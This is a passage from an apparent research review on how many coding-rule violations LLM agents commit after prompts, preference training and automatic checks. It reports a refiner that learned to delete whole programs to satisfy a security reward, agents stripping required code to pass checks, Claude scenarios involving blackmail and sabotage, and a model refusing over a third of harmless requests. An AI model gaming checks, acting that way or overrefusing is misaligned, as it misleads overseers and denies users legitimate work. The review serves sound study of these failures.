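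Other studies have found larger effects. In *Fortifying LLM-Based Code Generation with Graph-Based Reasoning on Secure Coding Practices* (2025), an explicit security prompt reduced the insecure share of Claude's code from 45% to 38% and of Gemini's from 53% to 38%, though on only 36 prompts. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that over 13% of frontier models' code was still vulnerable after a request for secure code, even when the prompt included the static analyser's guidelines. An automated search for better prompts then reduced the rate of weaknesses by up to 48% without lowering the share of code that passed its tests. Optimising a prompt against measured failures may thus reduce weaknesses much more than a general request does, although the 48% reduction is the best case.

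Broad requests can also backfire. In Kadam's tests, which used one answer per task, instructions to write high-quality code increased the number of maintainability warnings from a code analyser for every model tested. Such instructions don't specify what the analyser will flag.

The remaining violation rates in these studies range from 13% to 61%, but the studies used different tasks, models and detectors, so the rates don't show that one prompt is better than another. The change in the rate within each study is more informative than the remaining rate.

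### Instructions and examples compared

Bohr (2025), in *Show and Tell*, is one of the few experiments to test instructions and examples separately and together on code. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a small command-line program that reads CSV files, checks that they have the required columns and calculates some statistics. There were 160 sessions, 40 with each of four system prompts:

- an empty prompt, as the control
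- instructions to write the minimum code that works, with no defensive coding unless required and no docstrings unless a function's purpose isn't obvious
- two short sample functions, with no stated rules
- the instructions and the samples together

In a second turn, Bohr gave the model its own program and asked it to improve readability, maintainability and error handling. Almost all the programs worked in both turns (317 of 320), though the test was very simple. Length is in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes.

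| System prompt | Tokens, first version | Tokens, second version | Growth | Docstrings per function or class, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,560 | 2,826 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Examples | 2,036 | 2,304 | 13% | 1.00 |
| Instructions | 1,113 | 1,288 | 16% | 0.38 |
| Both | 759 | 885 | 17% | 0.28 |

Instructions cut the first version's length by 56%, examples by 20%, and the two together by 70%. Bohr describes the effects as additive, which is fair only in the sense that each contributed to the reduction. Instructions saved 1,447 tokens and examples 524, but together they saved 1,801, less than the sum of 1,971, so the effects overlap when measured in tokens. They reinforce each other when measured as ratios, since multiplying the two proportions predicts a program 35% as long as the control, and the actual figure was 30%.

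The docstring column is the closest the experiment comes to a violation rate. With the written instruction, functions had 0.38 docstrings on average, so at most about 38% of them broke the rule, and fewer if some needed explaining. The sample functions had no docstrings, yet with the samples alone the model documented nearly every function, as it did with no prompt. It did copy other features of the samples, and it split its programs into more functions than the control did. A convention of leaving something out may be hard to convey by example, because examples don't show that the omission was deliberate. Adding the samples to the written rule lowered the average from 0.38 to 0.28.

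Which of the prompts' effects lasted into the second turn depends on the measure. Bohr concludes that instructions restrain later growth and examples don't, which is right if growth is measured in tokens. Programs written with examples grew by 268 tokens, almost the same as the control's 266, compared with 175 for instructions and 126 for both. In percentages, the order reverses and the control grew least. The examples' initial effect didn't disappear, since programs written with them were 524 tokens shorter than the control's before the revision and 522 tokens shorter after it.

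The docstring rule weakened more clearly. After the request for readability, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.54 with instructions alone and from 0.28 to 0.40 with both, although the second increase could be due to chance. The request apparently led the model to add documentation that it had earlier been told to leave out. A team that measures only the first answer would miss this increase. Kadam describes a related result from SlopCodeBench, in which agents repeatedly extend their own code. Explicit guidance on quality made the code less verbose at the start but didn't slow its decline. So written instructions don't always restrain growth as Bohr's did.

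The experiment used one model, one task, one set of instructions and one set of examples. The examples also closely resembled the task. One sample function read a CSV file, and the other calculated a total, a count of unique users and an average for each type, the same statistics the program had to produce. The model could have shortened its code by copying the samples, without becoming more concise in general.

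### Examples of secure code

Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *The Illusion of Safety*, which tested examples on C++ code. They gave 100 competitive-programming tasks to three open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B). Each few-shot prompt contained the same two human-written solutions to other tasks. Both solutions compiled, passed all their tests and triggered no warnings from the analysers used to select them. The researchers then ran the models' programs with sanitizers, tools that report memory errors and undefined operations as a program runs.

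Of the programs generated without examples, 79 of 470 (16.8%) triggered a sanitizer, compared with 20 of 155 (12.9%) generated with examples. The odds ratio was 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 1.17), so the examples might have halved the odds of a violation or slightly increased them. Adjusting for how many functional tests the programs passed raised the ratio to 0.85. Human solutions to the same tasks triggered a sanitizer 8.3% of the time. Mahmud and colleagues say their test could detect only a reduction of about half, so it could have missed a smaller but still worthwhile effect.

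As with the docstrings, the examples don't make clear what the model should copy. The two clean programs have no memory errors, but the same is true of most programs that a model reads, and nothing in the examples identifies this as the feature to copy. Examples might work better if they came with a stated rule, or if each showed a specific protective step, such as a check before an array access.

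*SoK* (2025), a review of security in AI coding tools that includes its own experiments, placed a single function in the prompt, either with a known vulnerability or with that vulnerability patched. About 45% of the models' code was vulnerable at baseline. Vulnerable examples didn't raise the rate, and patched examples didn't clearly lower it. The authors attribute the remaining vulnerabilities to patterns the models learned in training.

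No published test appears to have added examples to a prompt that already stated a team's narrow coding rules and then counted violations per opportunity to break a rule. Bohr's comparison of instructions with and without examples comes closest, but it covers only one task. The drop from 15% to 12% in the invented figures at the start is therefore only a guess at how much examples might help.

### What a fair test of examples needs

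Adding examples to a prompt also makes it longer and puts more text between the rule and the task. Violations may fall because the extra code helped for reasons unrelated to the rule, or rise because the rule became easier to miss. Bohr's control prompt was empty, so it can't separate these effects. A better control has examples of the same length that don't demonstrate the rule. For the npm rule, both prompts could include the same worked task, with an answer that runs `pnpm add` in one and an answer that needs no new package in the other. The vulnerable and patched functions in *SoK* make a similar pair, because they presumably differ in little except the flaw.

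Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, show how to control a prompt experiment, although they didn't test examples or security instructions. They wrote 165 Python tasks at four levels of clarity, kept the length uniform across levels, removed any hint about security, and wrote two paraphrases of every prompt. The paraphrases changed the vulnerability rate for some classes of weakness by up to 5.6 points, averaged over ten models. Some of that change is probably sampling noise, but 5.6 points is larger than the 3.9-point difference that Mahmud and colleagues found between prompts with and without examples.

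The clarity of the task description mattered far more than paraphrasing. The rate of weaknesses in handling exceptional conditions rose from 23.1% with the clearest descriptions to 58.6% with the vaguest. An example can clarify a task as well as demonstrate a rule, especially if it resembles the task, so researchers who test with vague tasks could attribute to the rule an improvement that came from a clearer description.

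This is one reason to keep the examples unlike the test tasks. The other is that the agent can copy from the examples. If an example shows how to install a testing library with pnpm and the test task needs the same library, the agent can repeat the command without having learned anything about package managers. Mahmud and colleagues took their examples from tasks outside the test sample. In a single repository, a team could take examples from one kind of work, such as bug fixes, and test on another.

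A test also needs several sets of examples. Suppose a prompt has a 15% violation rate, and adding each of five sets in turn produces rates of 6%, 9%, 12%, 15% and 18%. The average drop is 3 percentage points, but a team that tried only one set could report anything from a 9-point drop to a 3-point rise. Running more tasks with the same set would only measure that set more precisely. Bohr cites earlier work which found that the choice of examples can substantially change the code a model writes, so such differences are plausible. The team should draw the sets at random from a larger pool, spread them across the tasks, and calculate the uncertainty from the differences between sets as well as between tasks.

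Adding examples may have only a small effect, because the written rules have already prevented the easier violations. Detecting a fall in the violation rate from 15% to 12% with 80% probability takes about 2,000 independent chances to break a rule in each condition. The sanitizer comparison had only 155 programs in the condition with examples.

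## How many violations remain after preference training?

AlquistCoder, a coding assistant built for a security competition, wrote insecure code in 26% of one set of tests after supervised fine-tuning and in about 9% after preference training. Some of that improvement may have come from other parts of the system. The theory behind preference training also implies that some violations will remain, but it does not reliably predict how many.

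### How direct preference optimization works

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a form of preference training called DPO. Earlier methods trained a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to raise the assistant's score from that model. DPO trains the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

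Each pair belongs to a prompt, x. For the rule "use pnpm", the prompt might ask for a date library. The preferred answer, y_w, runs `pnpm add`, and the rejected answer, y_l, runs `npm install`. A frozen copy of the model, known as the reference model, keeps the weights from before training. The training program computes how probable each answer is under the model in training, π_θ, and under the reference model, π_ref. It then combines these into a margin:

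m = log[π_θ(y_w | x) ÷ π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π_θ(y_l | x) ÷ π_ref(y_l | x)]

The margin is positive if training has made the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Training changes the weights θ to lower the average loss over all pairs. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The strength parameter β is positive, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

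At the start, the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the pnpm answer's probability and halves the npm answer's, m becomes log 4, or about 1.39. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626. Each pair's influence on the weights is proportional to σ(−βm), which is 0.5 at the start and about 0.05 once βm reaches 3. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong.

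### Why some violations remain

Rafailov and colleagues derive the loss from a goal with two parts: earn a high reward, but don't move far from the reference model. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' answers differ. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that DPO keeps this constraint implicitly, through the reference model in the loss. The best possible model under this goal is

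π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

where r(x, y) is the reward for an answer and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that all answers that keep the rule earn the same reward, and all answers that break it earn D less. Dividing the probability of breaking the rule by the probability of keeping it cancels Z(x), which leaves

odds of a violation after training = odds before × e^(−D/β)

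A violation rate of 30% means odds of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. If D/β is 3, training multiplies these by 0.05, giving odds of 0.021 and a rate of about 2.1%. The same training leaves very different rates for other starting points:

| D/β | Starting rate 5% | Starting rate 30% | Starting rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 13.6% | 59.5% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 16.6% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

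The rate stays above zero for any finite D/β, because e^(−D/β) is always positive. If the original model could break the rule on some prompt, the trained model can too.

The formula predicts violation rates poorly, though. If reviewers prefer the rule-keeping answer 95% of the time, DPO's preference model implies D = log(0.95 ÷ 0.05), or about 2.9. With β = 0.1, D/β is about 29, and a 30% violation rate would fall below one in a trillion. If a program labels the pairs and always picks the rule-keeping answer, no finite gap fits the labels, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

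Trained models break rules far more often than that, so most of their remaining violations must have other causes. Training may stop well short of the optimum, some labels may be wrong, or the pairs may not cover the situations that matter. Because the formula applies to each prompt separately, pairs about adding a library may do little for a session in which the agent finds a package missing while fixing a bug.

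### Ranking accuracy is not a violation rate

Reports on preference training often give ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which the margin is positive. Ranking accuracy can reach 100% while the model still breaks the rule most of the time. Suppose training raises the frequency of the pnpm answer from 20% to 25% and lowers that of the npm answer from 80% to 75%. The margin is positive, so the pair counts as correctly ranked, but the violation rate is still 75%.

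A stricter measure is how often the trained model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This can mislead too, because the loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers compare. Training could lower the probability of the pnpm answer from 20% to 10% and that of the npm answer from 80% to 5%, with the other 85% going to `yarn add`, which uses a third package manager and also breaks the rule. Both accuracy measures would be perfect, but the violation rate would have risen from 80% to 90%. To find the residual rate, a team has to let the trained model write its own answers to new tasks and check those.

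### Pairs from the model's own mistakes

DPO needs answers that break the rule, and these can be scarce. *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) found that only about 0.7% of an ordinary set of coding instructions led to code with a recognised security weakness. SafeCoder, an earlier project, got only 465 examples from real security fixes in 145 million commits.

ProSec provokes the mistakes instead:

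1. A language model rewrites ordinary tasks so that they invite a particular weakness, for instance by asking for a web page that displays what users type.
2. The model to be trained answers each task several times, and a static analyser picks out the insecure answers.
3. The same model receives its insecure code with a description of the weakness and tries to fix it.
4. Each fix that passes the analyser becomes the preferred answer, paired with the insecure original.

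Step 3 works because a model can often fix a weakness once somebody points it out. Having the model write both answers also limits how much training changes the rest of its behaviour.

Xu and colleagues found that a model trained only on these pairs can start adding protective code everywhere. For example, code that makes text safe for a web page can garble the output of a command-line program. They therefore added pairs for ordinary tasks that prefer the ordinary code over the security fix. To choose these pairs, they trained a trial model on the security pairs alone and looked for ordinary answers that became less likely as the secure ones became more likely.

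A team's own rules may need similar counterexamples. A model trained only on pairs that favour pnpm might use it in repositories that depend on npm. Adding pairs from those repositories that favour npm would help the model learn when the rule applies.

ProSec's main result is that its models were 25.2% to 35.4% more secure than models trained on SafeCoder's data. That comparison is relative, so it doesn't show the rate of violations that remain.

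### AlquistCoder

In *AlquistCoder*, Kobza, Černý and colleagues report results at each stage of training. They started from an 8-billion-parameter model that Amazon supplied for its Nova AI Challenge, where some teams build coding assistants and others attack them. The paper calls its method "constitution-guided", but its constitutions are mostly lists of topics, algorithms and weaknesses that keep the generated training data varied, not principles for the model to follow.

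Supervised fine-tuning used about 700,000 examples, and DPO then used 22,000 pairs. Many pairs set safe code from Claude 3.5 Sonnet against insecure code that AlquistCoder had written for the same request. Others came from successful attacks on the system. The table converts the paper's security scores to violation rates:

| Version | Insecure code | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | Coding problems solved |
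|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.2% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 51.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 26.4% | 17% | 26.0% | 57.2% |
| After DPO, version 1 | 10.0% | 10% | 36.5% | 56.9% |
| After DPO, version 2 | 8.8% | 9.2% | 1.7% | 55.3% |

The odds of insecure code fell by a factor of about 3.7 from the second row to the last, which corresponds to a D/β of only 1.3 in the formula above.

Even this may overstate the effect of DPO. The figures for AlquistCoder include the effect of its guardrails, classifiers that screen requests and send insecure code back for another attempt. Kobza and colleagues trained the output guardrail on the final preference data, so the earlier version may have had a different one or none. CodeGuru, Amazon's static analyser, helped to choose the training pairs and also scored the security tests. The program that carried out the attacks also supplied some of the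 training pairs.

The refusal column covers harmless requests that follow several malicious ones in the same conversation. Version 1 refused more than a third of these harmless requests, which a team measuring only insecure code would have missed. Version 2 refused very few and wrote slightly more secure code, so the security gain didn't require frequent refusals.

The public benchmark CyberSecEval 2 provides a better check because it has its own detector and Kobza and colleagues didn't train on the tests they report. Without guardrails, the trained model wrote insecure code in 7.4% of tasks that started from an instruction and 10.8% of those that started from unfinished code. With guardrails, the rates were 6.0% and 10.5%, and refusals of legitimate security requests rose from 3.9% to 12.0%. The guardrails added little security, so most of the security presumably came from training. But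 the comparison leaves out the model before DPO, so it can't separate the effect of DPO from that of supervised fine-tuning.

In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, the other two-stage study, adding DPO moved the range of secure-code rates by less than one percentage point. AlquistCoder's larger gain might have come from training on preference pairs that targeted its own failures, but neither study tested this.

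### Training against a checker

Purpl3pwn3rs, a team from Carnegie Mellon University, entered the same competition. *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*, by Naik, Xie and colleagues, reports that the team struggled to get secure output from supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. They turned to a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need preference pairs. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores each one, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average.

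They used it to train a refiner, a model that rewrites another model's code to remove vulnerabilities. The refiner fixed 46% of vulnerable programs from the third tournament after supervised fine-tuning and 85% after reinforcement learning. Every program in the test began with a vulnerability, so the remaining 15% is the share the refiner failed to fix. CodeGuru supplied both the training reward and the test score. Naik and colleagues add that results on old attacks overestimate performance, since live attackers would adapt to the new refiner.

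The first reward gave one point for code that CodeGuru classified as safe and none for vulnerable code, and the model soon learned to delete the whole program. Rewarding similarity to a known fix prevented this but stalled learning, because a vulnerability can have many valid fixes. A reward that included a judge's rating of the fix worked better, but the answers grew so long that the team had to penalise length.

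The team also applied reinforcement learning to the model that writes the first answer. Even after they added more examples of failures to the data, 87.5% of prompts gave no training signal, because the model's five answers to each prompt all received the same score. The same problem arises whenever violations become rare, because a model that breaks a rule once in 200 attempts will seldom break it in a group of five, so there is usually no violation to penalise.

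Low rates in a team's own tests can also mislead. Before that round of reinforcement learning, the first model had produced 98.5% fewer vulnerabilities than the untrained model on an in-house test. In the third tournament, a system that combined this model with a refiner still produced vulnerable code in 11% of conversations. The two figures measure different things, but live attackers found weaknesses that the in-house test hadn't revealed.

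### Secure code that also works

*DeepGuard* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a program as a success only if it is both secure and correct. The method trains a component to score code for security, using a contrastive loss that pushes apart the scores of secure and vulnerable versions of the same code. It also trains the model to imitate the secure versions and slightly steers its choice of tokens as it generates code. The results therefore reflect the combined effect of this training and steering, not of preference training.

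The table shows results for two sizes of the model Qwen2.5-Coder, with SafeCoder's training method for comparison:

| Method | 3B: code works | 3B: working code that is insecure | 3B: works and is secure | 7B: works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.0% | 23.5% | 69.6% | 61.9% |
| Security prompt only | 85.4% | 27.1% | 62.3% | 70.2% |
| SafeCoder | 63.9% | 17.7% | 52.7% | 67.4% |
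| DeepGuard | 86.7% | 6.8% | 80.8% | 73.4% |

On the smaller model, SafeCoder lowered the insecure share of working code from 23.5% to 17.7%. But more than a third of its programs didn't work, so it produced fewer usable programs than the original model. DeepGuard reduced the insecure share much more, but the share of code that worked fell by about 4 percentage points.

Training with DeepGuard beat the security prompt by 18.5 points on the smaller model but by only 3.1 on the larger one. The table doesn't include results for the two combined, so it's unclear whether using both would work better than either alone.

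### Situations unlike the training data

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the effects of training extend at Anthropic. The experiments measured misconduct in invented scenarios, not violations of coding rules. In these scenarios, Claude has a goal and can pursue it by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Most of the training was supervised fine-tuning or training on documents, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference training.

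Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Kutasov and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar scenarios, which lowered the rate only to 15%. Selecting examples by their scores from Anthropic's preference model worked even less well. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well lowered the rate to about 3%.

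Training on scenarios similar to the test improved the test result but not the results of separate audits, which looked for misconduct in other situations. In a different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice, so Claude has nothing to gain. Training on this dataset improved the test result as much with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better in a broader audit.

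Kutasov and colleagues trace much of the original problem to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, while the tests let Claude use tools. A coding team could have a similar mismatch if its preference pairs contain single answers but its agent runs dozens of commands. Adding reasons to the preferred answers might help with coding rules too, but these experiments don't test that. Tsuchida and colleagues found that the effect of giving a reason in a prompt varied from model to model.

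### Testing a trained model

A team that trains a model on its own rules should keep the checkpoint (the saved weights) from just before preference training. The team can then run that checkpoint and the preference-trained model on the same tasks, with and without the rules in the prompt, which fills four of the eight cells in the full design described earlier. If the team compared the trained model with the vendor's original instead, the difference would also include the effects of any supervised fine-tuning done before preference training.

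Some of the test tasks should come from repositories that supplied no training pairs. If the model uses pnpm correctly only in repositories it was trained on, it may have learned their names or layout instead of the rule. Testing rules that were absent from training shows whether the model has become better at following rules in general. A team that trained on ten fixed rules may not need this second test, but it matters if the rules change every month.

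The detector should be one that didn't label the training pairs, as in AlquistCoder's CyberSecEval 2 tests, or people should label a sample.

Finally, the team has to count refusals and broken code. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, each with one chance to break a rule, and breaks it 30 times. After training, it refuses 40 tasks and breaks the rule in 6 of the other 60. Its violation rate has fallen from 30% to 10%, or to 6% if the team counts refusals as following the rule. But the number of completed tasks that follow the rule has dropped from 70 to 54, and the number of usable ones is lower still if some of that code doesn't work.

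## How many violations remain after automatic checks?

In Sharma's ContextCov experiment, 33% of a coding agent's patches contained at least one flagged violation when the agent had only a project rule file. Automatic checks lowered that to 11.7%. However, the experiment used the same checks to enforce the rules and count violations, and a second language model that reviewed the patches found almost no difference between the two conditions. TellOnce used separate checks for scoring and found a smaller effect, with the share of applicable checks violated falling from 46% to 30%.

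### From a written rule to a check

ContextCov first splits the rule file by its headings, because a line like "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" may not apply to the rest of the project. A language model then uses the headings to rewrite each line as a rule that makes sense on its own. Next, it sorts the rules by what a check must examine: commands, source code, dependencies between modules, or the purpose of a change.

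ContextCov turns rules about commands into wrapper scripts like the one for npm. For a rule about source code, the model writes a short program that queries the syntax tree. For example, one rule in VS Code's file is to prefer `async/await` to `then` calls, two ways for JavaScript code to wait for a result. The generated program finds each `then` call and reports its file and line. ContextCov tests that the program runs before accepting it, then stores it in a file that developers can read and edit. Once these checks are in place, only the rules about purpose need a language model to judge them.

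When a check fails, the agent receives the rule and the location of the violation, changes the code, and resubmits it. The agent had up to five such rounds. Any violation left after the last round stayed in the patch.

ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly. For example, given the rule "Use pnpm", it blocks npm, yarn and bun throughout the project, even if the team meant the rule for only one folder. Sharma prefers false alarms to missed violations because developers can correct a false alarm by making the rule more precise. That is reasonable when a developer is available, but an agent running overnight may use its repair rounds trying to follow a restriction that nobody intended.

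### ContextCov on 300 tasks

The experiment used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug reports from 12 Python projects. The reports predate agent rule files, so Sharma had a language model write one for each project from its contributor guide, linter settings and test configuration. ContextCov turned these files into 788 checks. A program can almost certainly check a rule that comes from linter settings, so a team's own rule file might produce fewer usable checks.

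GPT-5.2 did each task in the OpenCode harness under three conditions: with the rule file alone, with the rule file and ContextCov's checks, and with the rule file and a critic, Claude Opus 4.5, that reviewed each patch and gave written feedback. The table compares the first two.

| Result over 300 tasks | Rule file alone | Rule file and checks |
|---|---|---|
| No flagged violation | 201 (67.0%) | 265 (88.3%) |
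| Mean flagged violations per task | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code passes the functional tests | 159 (53.0%) | 172 (57.3%) |
| Passes the tests with no flagged violation | 110 (36.7%) | 156 (52.0%) |

The number of tasks with a violation fell by 65%, from 99 to 35, while the mean number of violations fell by 77%. The mean fell further because the patches that still had violations averaged about 1.2 each, compared with 1.9 with the rule file alone. Neither figure gives the violation rate per opportunity, which depends on how often each rule applied.

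Sharma found that all the remaining violations were in source code, with none in commands or architecture. The result for commands is almost guaranteed, because the wrapper stops every command that its check recognises as forbidden. An agent could still have achieved the same effect as a forbidden command by using one that the check didn't recognise.

The last row of the table is probably the most useful to a team, since it counts patches that both work and have no flagged violations. The improvement in working code alone is less certain. With checks, the agent solved 22 tasks that it failed without them, and failed 9 that it had solved (p = 0.031, not corrected for the paper's three comparisons). Two projects, Django and SymPy, had a net gain of 14 tasks, while the other ten had a net loss of one. Extra attempts don't seem to explain the gain, because the agent with the critic had the same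 limit of five rounds, used more of them on average (2.85 against 1.67) and solved only 52.3% of tasks. The checks at least didn't reduce the overall share of working code.

Sharma also gives a clean-task rate of 50.3% for the condition with the critic, and concludes that the critic's feedback introduced more violations than it corrected. Sharma attributes this figure to ContextCov's checks, but it may come from the critic's own verdicts. A separate table of those verdicts has the same count of clean patches (151 of 300) and the same mean number of violations (1.01). The checks and the critic disagree widely about the other two sets of patches, so this exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If these numbers are the critic's, the clean-task rate by ContextCov's checks is unknown, and there is no evidence that the critic made things worse.

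### When the enforcing check also keeps the score

Suppose the checks can detect a share *s* of the real violations, and the agent then repairs a share *r* of those it is told about. The undetected violations stay where they are, so

real violations remaining = violations before × (1 − s × r)

If the same checks are also used for scoring, the violations they miss are never counted, and the measured reduction is *r*. ContextCov reported a measured reduction of 77%. If its checks detected 90% of real violations, the true reduction would be about 69%. If they detected 60%, it would be about 46%.

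Sharma measured how often the checks' flags were right, but didn't measure *s*. The checks flagged 5,435 possible violations in the projects' existing code, and human reviewers agreed with 82.8% of a random sample of 384. The figure may differ for code written by agents, and it doesn't account for violations that the checks missed. An agent that receives a wrong flag will change code that already followed the rule, which improves the score without removing a real violation.

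The critic also reviewed the final patches from both conditions against the rule files. It found no violations in 29.2% of the patches made with the rule file alone and 30.1% of those made with checks, and it raised an average of 1.15 complaints per patch in both conditions. Sharma suggests that the critic complains about things the checks don't cover. If those complaints are valid, about 70% of patches break a rule that the checks can't detect. The critic might also raise so many false complaints that they hide a real difference. Human reviewers tested this model only on individual flags, where it agreed with them 85.4% of the time, and finding violations in a whole patch is harder. The checks' benefit therefore still lacks independent confirmation, though the critic's result doesn't show that they failed.

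Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, measured how much the choice of scorer matters. They used warnings from the static analysers Semgrep and Bandit to guide three models as they wrote Python, and judged security by other means. Their results also show that *s* can vary widely. On the SecEvalPlus benchmark, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the working programs that failed a security test, so even perfect repair of every flagged program would have left more than 94% insecure. On RiskyPy, whose tasks were selected because analysers tend to flag the solutions, they flagged 80% to 94% of the insecure programs.

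Lunghi and colleagues tested four analyser-guided methods with each of three models on RiskyPy and compared all 12 combinations with unguided code. The share of programs that worked and had no analyser warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share that worked and that a language model judged secure rose significantly in only 2.

Even where guidance helped, it improved security much less than it reduced warnings. A method called Steering raised DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's share of working programs without warnings by 47 percentage points, but raised its share of working, secure programs by 12, from 52.5% to 64.4%. A control method in which the model criticised and revised its own code without an analyser reached 63.5%. Much of the security gain may therefore be available without the checks, although this control used about ten times as many tokens as Steering.

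The independent judge agreed with each of two experts on about 73% of a sample of 50 programs, and the experts agreed with each other on only 66%. Noise like this can hide real gains, so "2 of 12" may be too pessimistic. But noise doesn't easily explain the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Steering raised the share of its programs that worked and had no warnings by 21.9 points, while the share that worked and were secure fell by 2.7 points.

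### Checks from one user's corrections

TellOnce builds its checks from what a user says to the agent, such as a complaint that it has left debug files behind again. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) first presented the system as TRACE in *Getting Better at Working With You*.

To measure whether agents follow preferences they have access to, they collected about two months of one AI researcher's sessions with coding agents. They found 142 occasions on which the researcher corrected the agent, and set 19 aside as test tasks with 29 checks. The other 123 supplied the rules and memories. The test prompts didn't mention the preference being tested. Six models did the tasks under five conditions:

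| Supplied to the agent | Compliance | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% | 68.4% |
| Memories retrieved from past corrections | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| All rules | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| Relevant rules only | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Relevant rules and checks | 70.1% | 29.9% |

Retrieved memories helped much less than written rules. A memory might record that the user likes agents to clean up debug files, but it doesn't specify when this applies or what the agent should inspect before finishing.

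Supplying only the relevant rules instead of all of them made almost no difference, so most of the 16-point improvement in the last row probably comes from checking. The rules in that condition were also divided more finely, which may have contributed.

Checks therefore removed about 35% of the violations that remained after the assistant was given relevant rules, roughly half the reduction ContextCov measured. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models, tasks and rules were different. But the smaller figure is more credible as a measure of real compliance, at least for this one user, because one author wrote TellOnce's scoring checks by hand, another audited them, and no test task contributed to the rules used for enforcement.

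The TRACE version also reported results on new tasks, with simulated users supplying the corrections. On coding tasks, the share of outputs with a violation fell from 100% to 37.6% in familiar scenarios and to 2.0% in unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar tasks from a memory benchmark, the share was still 97.0%, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to requirements that no rule covered. Rules are unlikely to work better in unfamiliar scenarios, so the range from 2.0% to 97.0% probably depends mostly on which preferences each set of tasks involved. These results don't apply to the current TellOnce, which has a redesigned checker and a different test.

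### Fixes that break working code

An agent can pass a check by removing something the task needs. In Steering, the harness runs Semgrep after every line of code. If Semgrep gives a warning, the harness deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. It does this up to five times per program.

Lunghi and colleagues tried this on 84 tasks from BaxBench, in which models write small web servers. The tasks require each server to accept connections on all its network addresses, because the tests can't reach it otherwise. Semgrep has a rule against this setting because it can expose a program by accident. The researchers instructed the models to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task. The models still removed the required setting in 79 of the 83 cases where the warning appeared and the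 unguided program had worked.

For DeepSeek, the share of programs that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and resisted attack fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. The share that the researchers successfully attacked also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, partly because the attacks couldn't reach the broken servers. A team that counted only warnings or successful attacks would have recorded an improvement.

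Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out such warnings before the model sees them, since telling it to ignore them wasn't enough. A team can find such warnings by running each new check on code it already knows to be correct. If the check flags something the project needs, the rule requires an exception.

The damage also depends on how much code the fix affects. Replacing Python's standard XML parser with a safer one usually changes little code. DeepSeek fixed 30 of the 99 programs flagged for the standard parser and broke 2. Removing `eval`, a function that runs text as code, often means restructuring the program. DeepSeek fixed 21 of the 33 programs flagged for `eval` and broke none, but Qwen2.5-72B fixed 2 of 63 and broke 23. Switching to a weaker model may therefore make a useful check harmful.

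### Checking during generation

Some checks can act before the model has finished a line. *TreeCoder* (Princis, Sharma and David, 2026) treats code generation as a search through a tree of partial programs. The model proposes next tokens, and constraint functions test the resulting partial programs. When a constraint detects a violation, that branch gets a score of zero and the search continues elsewhere. This improved the accuracy of small open models on Python, SQL and Rust tasks, but accuracy doesn't measure how many violations remain.

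The approach requires control over how the model chooses its tokens, which a team using a hosted model may not have. The constraint also has to be checkable in unfinished code. A ban on `eval` can apply as soon as the model writes the call, but a required test may be missing from a partial program only because the model hasn't written it yet.

### Why the other layers still matter

The formula above shows that an agent's violation rate before automatic checks still affects how many violations remain after them. If the checks detect 60% of violations and the agent repairs 90% of those, a starting rate of 15% falls to 6.9%, and a starting rate of 3% falls to 1.4%. Most of the difference between final rates still comes from the other layers. The checks may also detect a smaller share of the violations that remain after a good prompt or preference training, because those are probably less obvious.

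Many rules have no reliable automatic check. Zhou and colleagues tested TellOnce's check compiler on 31 clearly specified rules. Nineteen couldn't be judged reliably from what the system could observe while the agent worked, and the compiler correctly produced no checks for those. For 8 of the other 12, it produced a check that passed all its validation cases. If an agent broke each of the 31 rules 45% of the time, perfect enforcement of those 8 would still leave an overall violation rate of about 33%.

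A check can catch violations only if the system selects it for the task. TellOnce selected 93.3% of the applicable rules when its library held 47 rules, and 80.0% when it held 497.

Some checks also run too late to prevent a violation. A check that runs after a command can report that the agent deleted the wrong file, but it can't undo the deletion.

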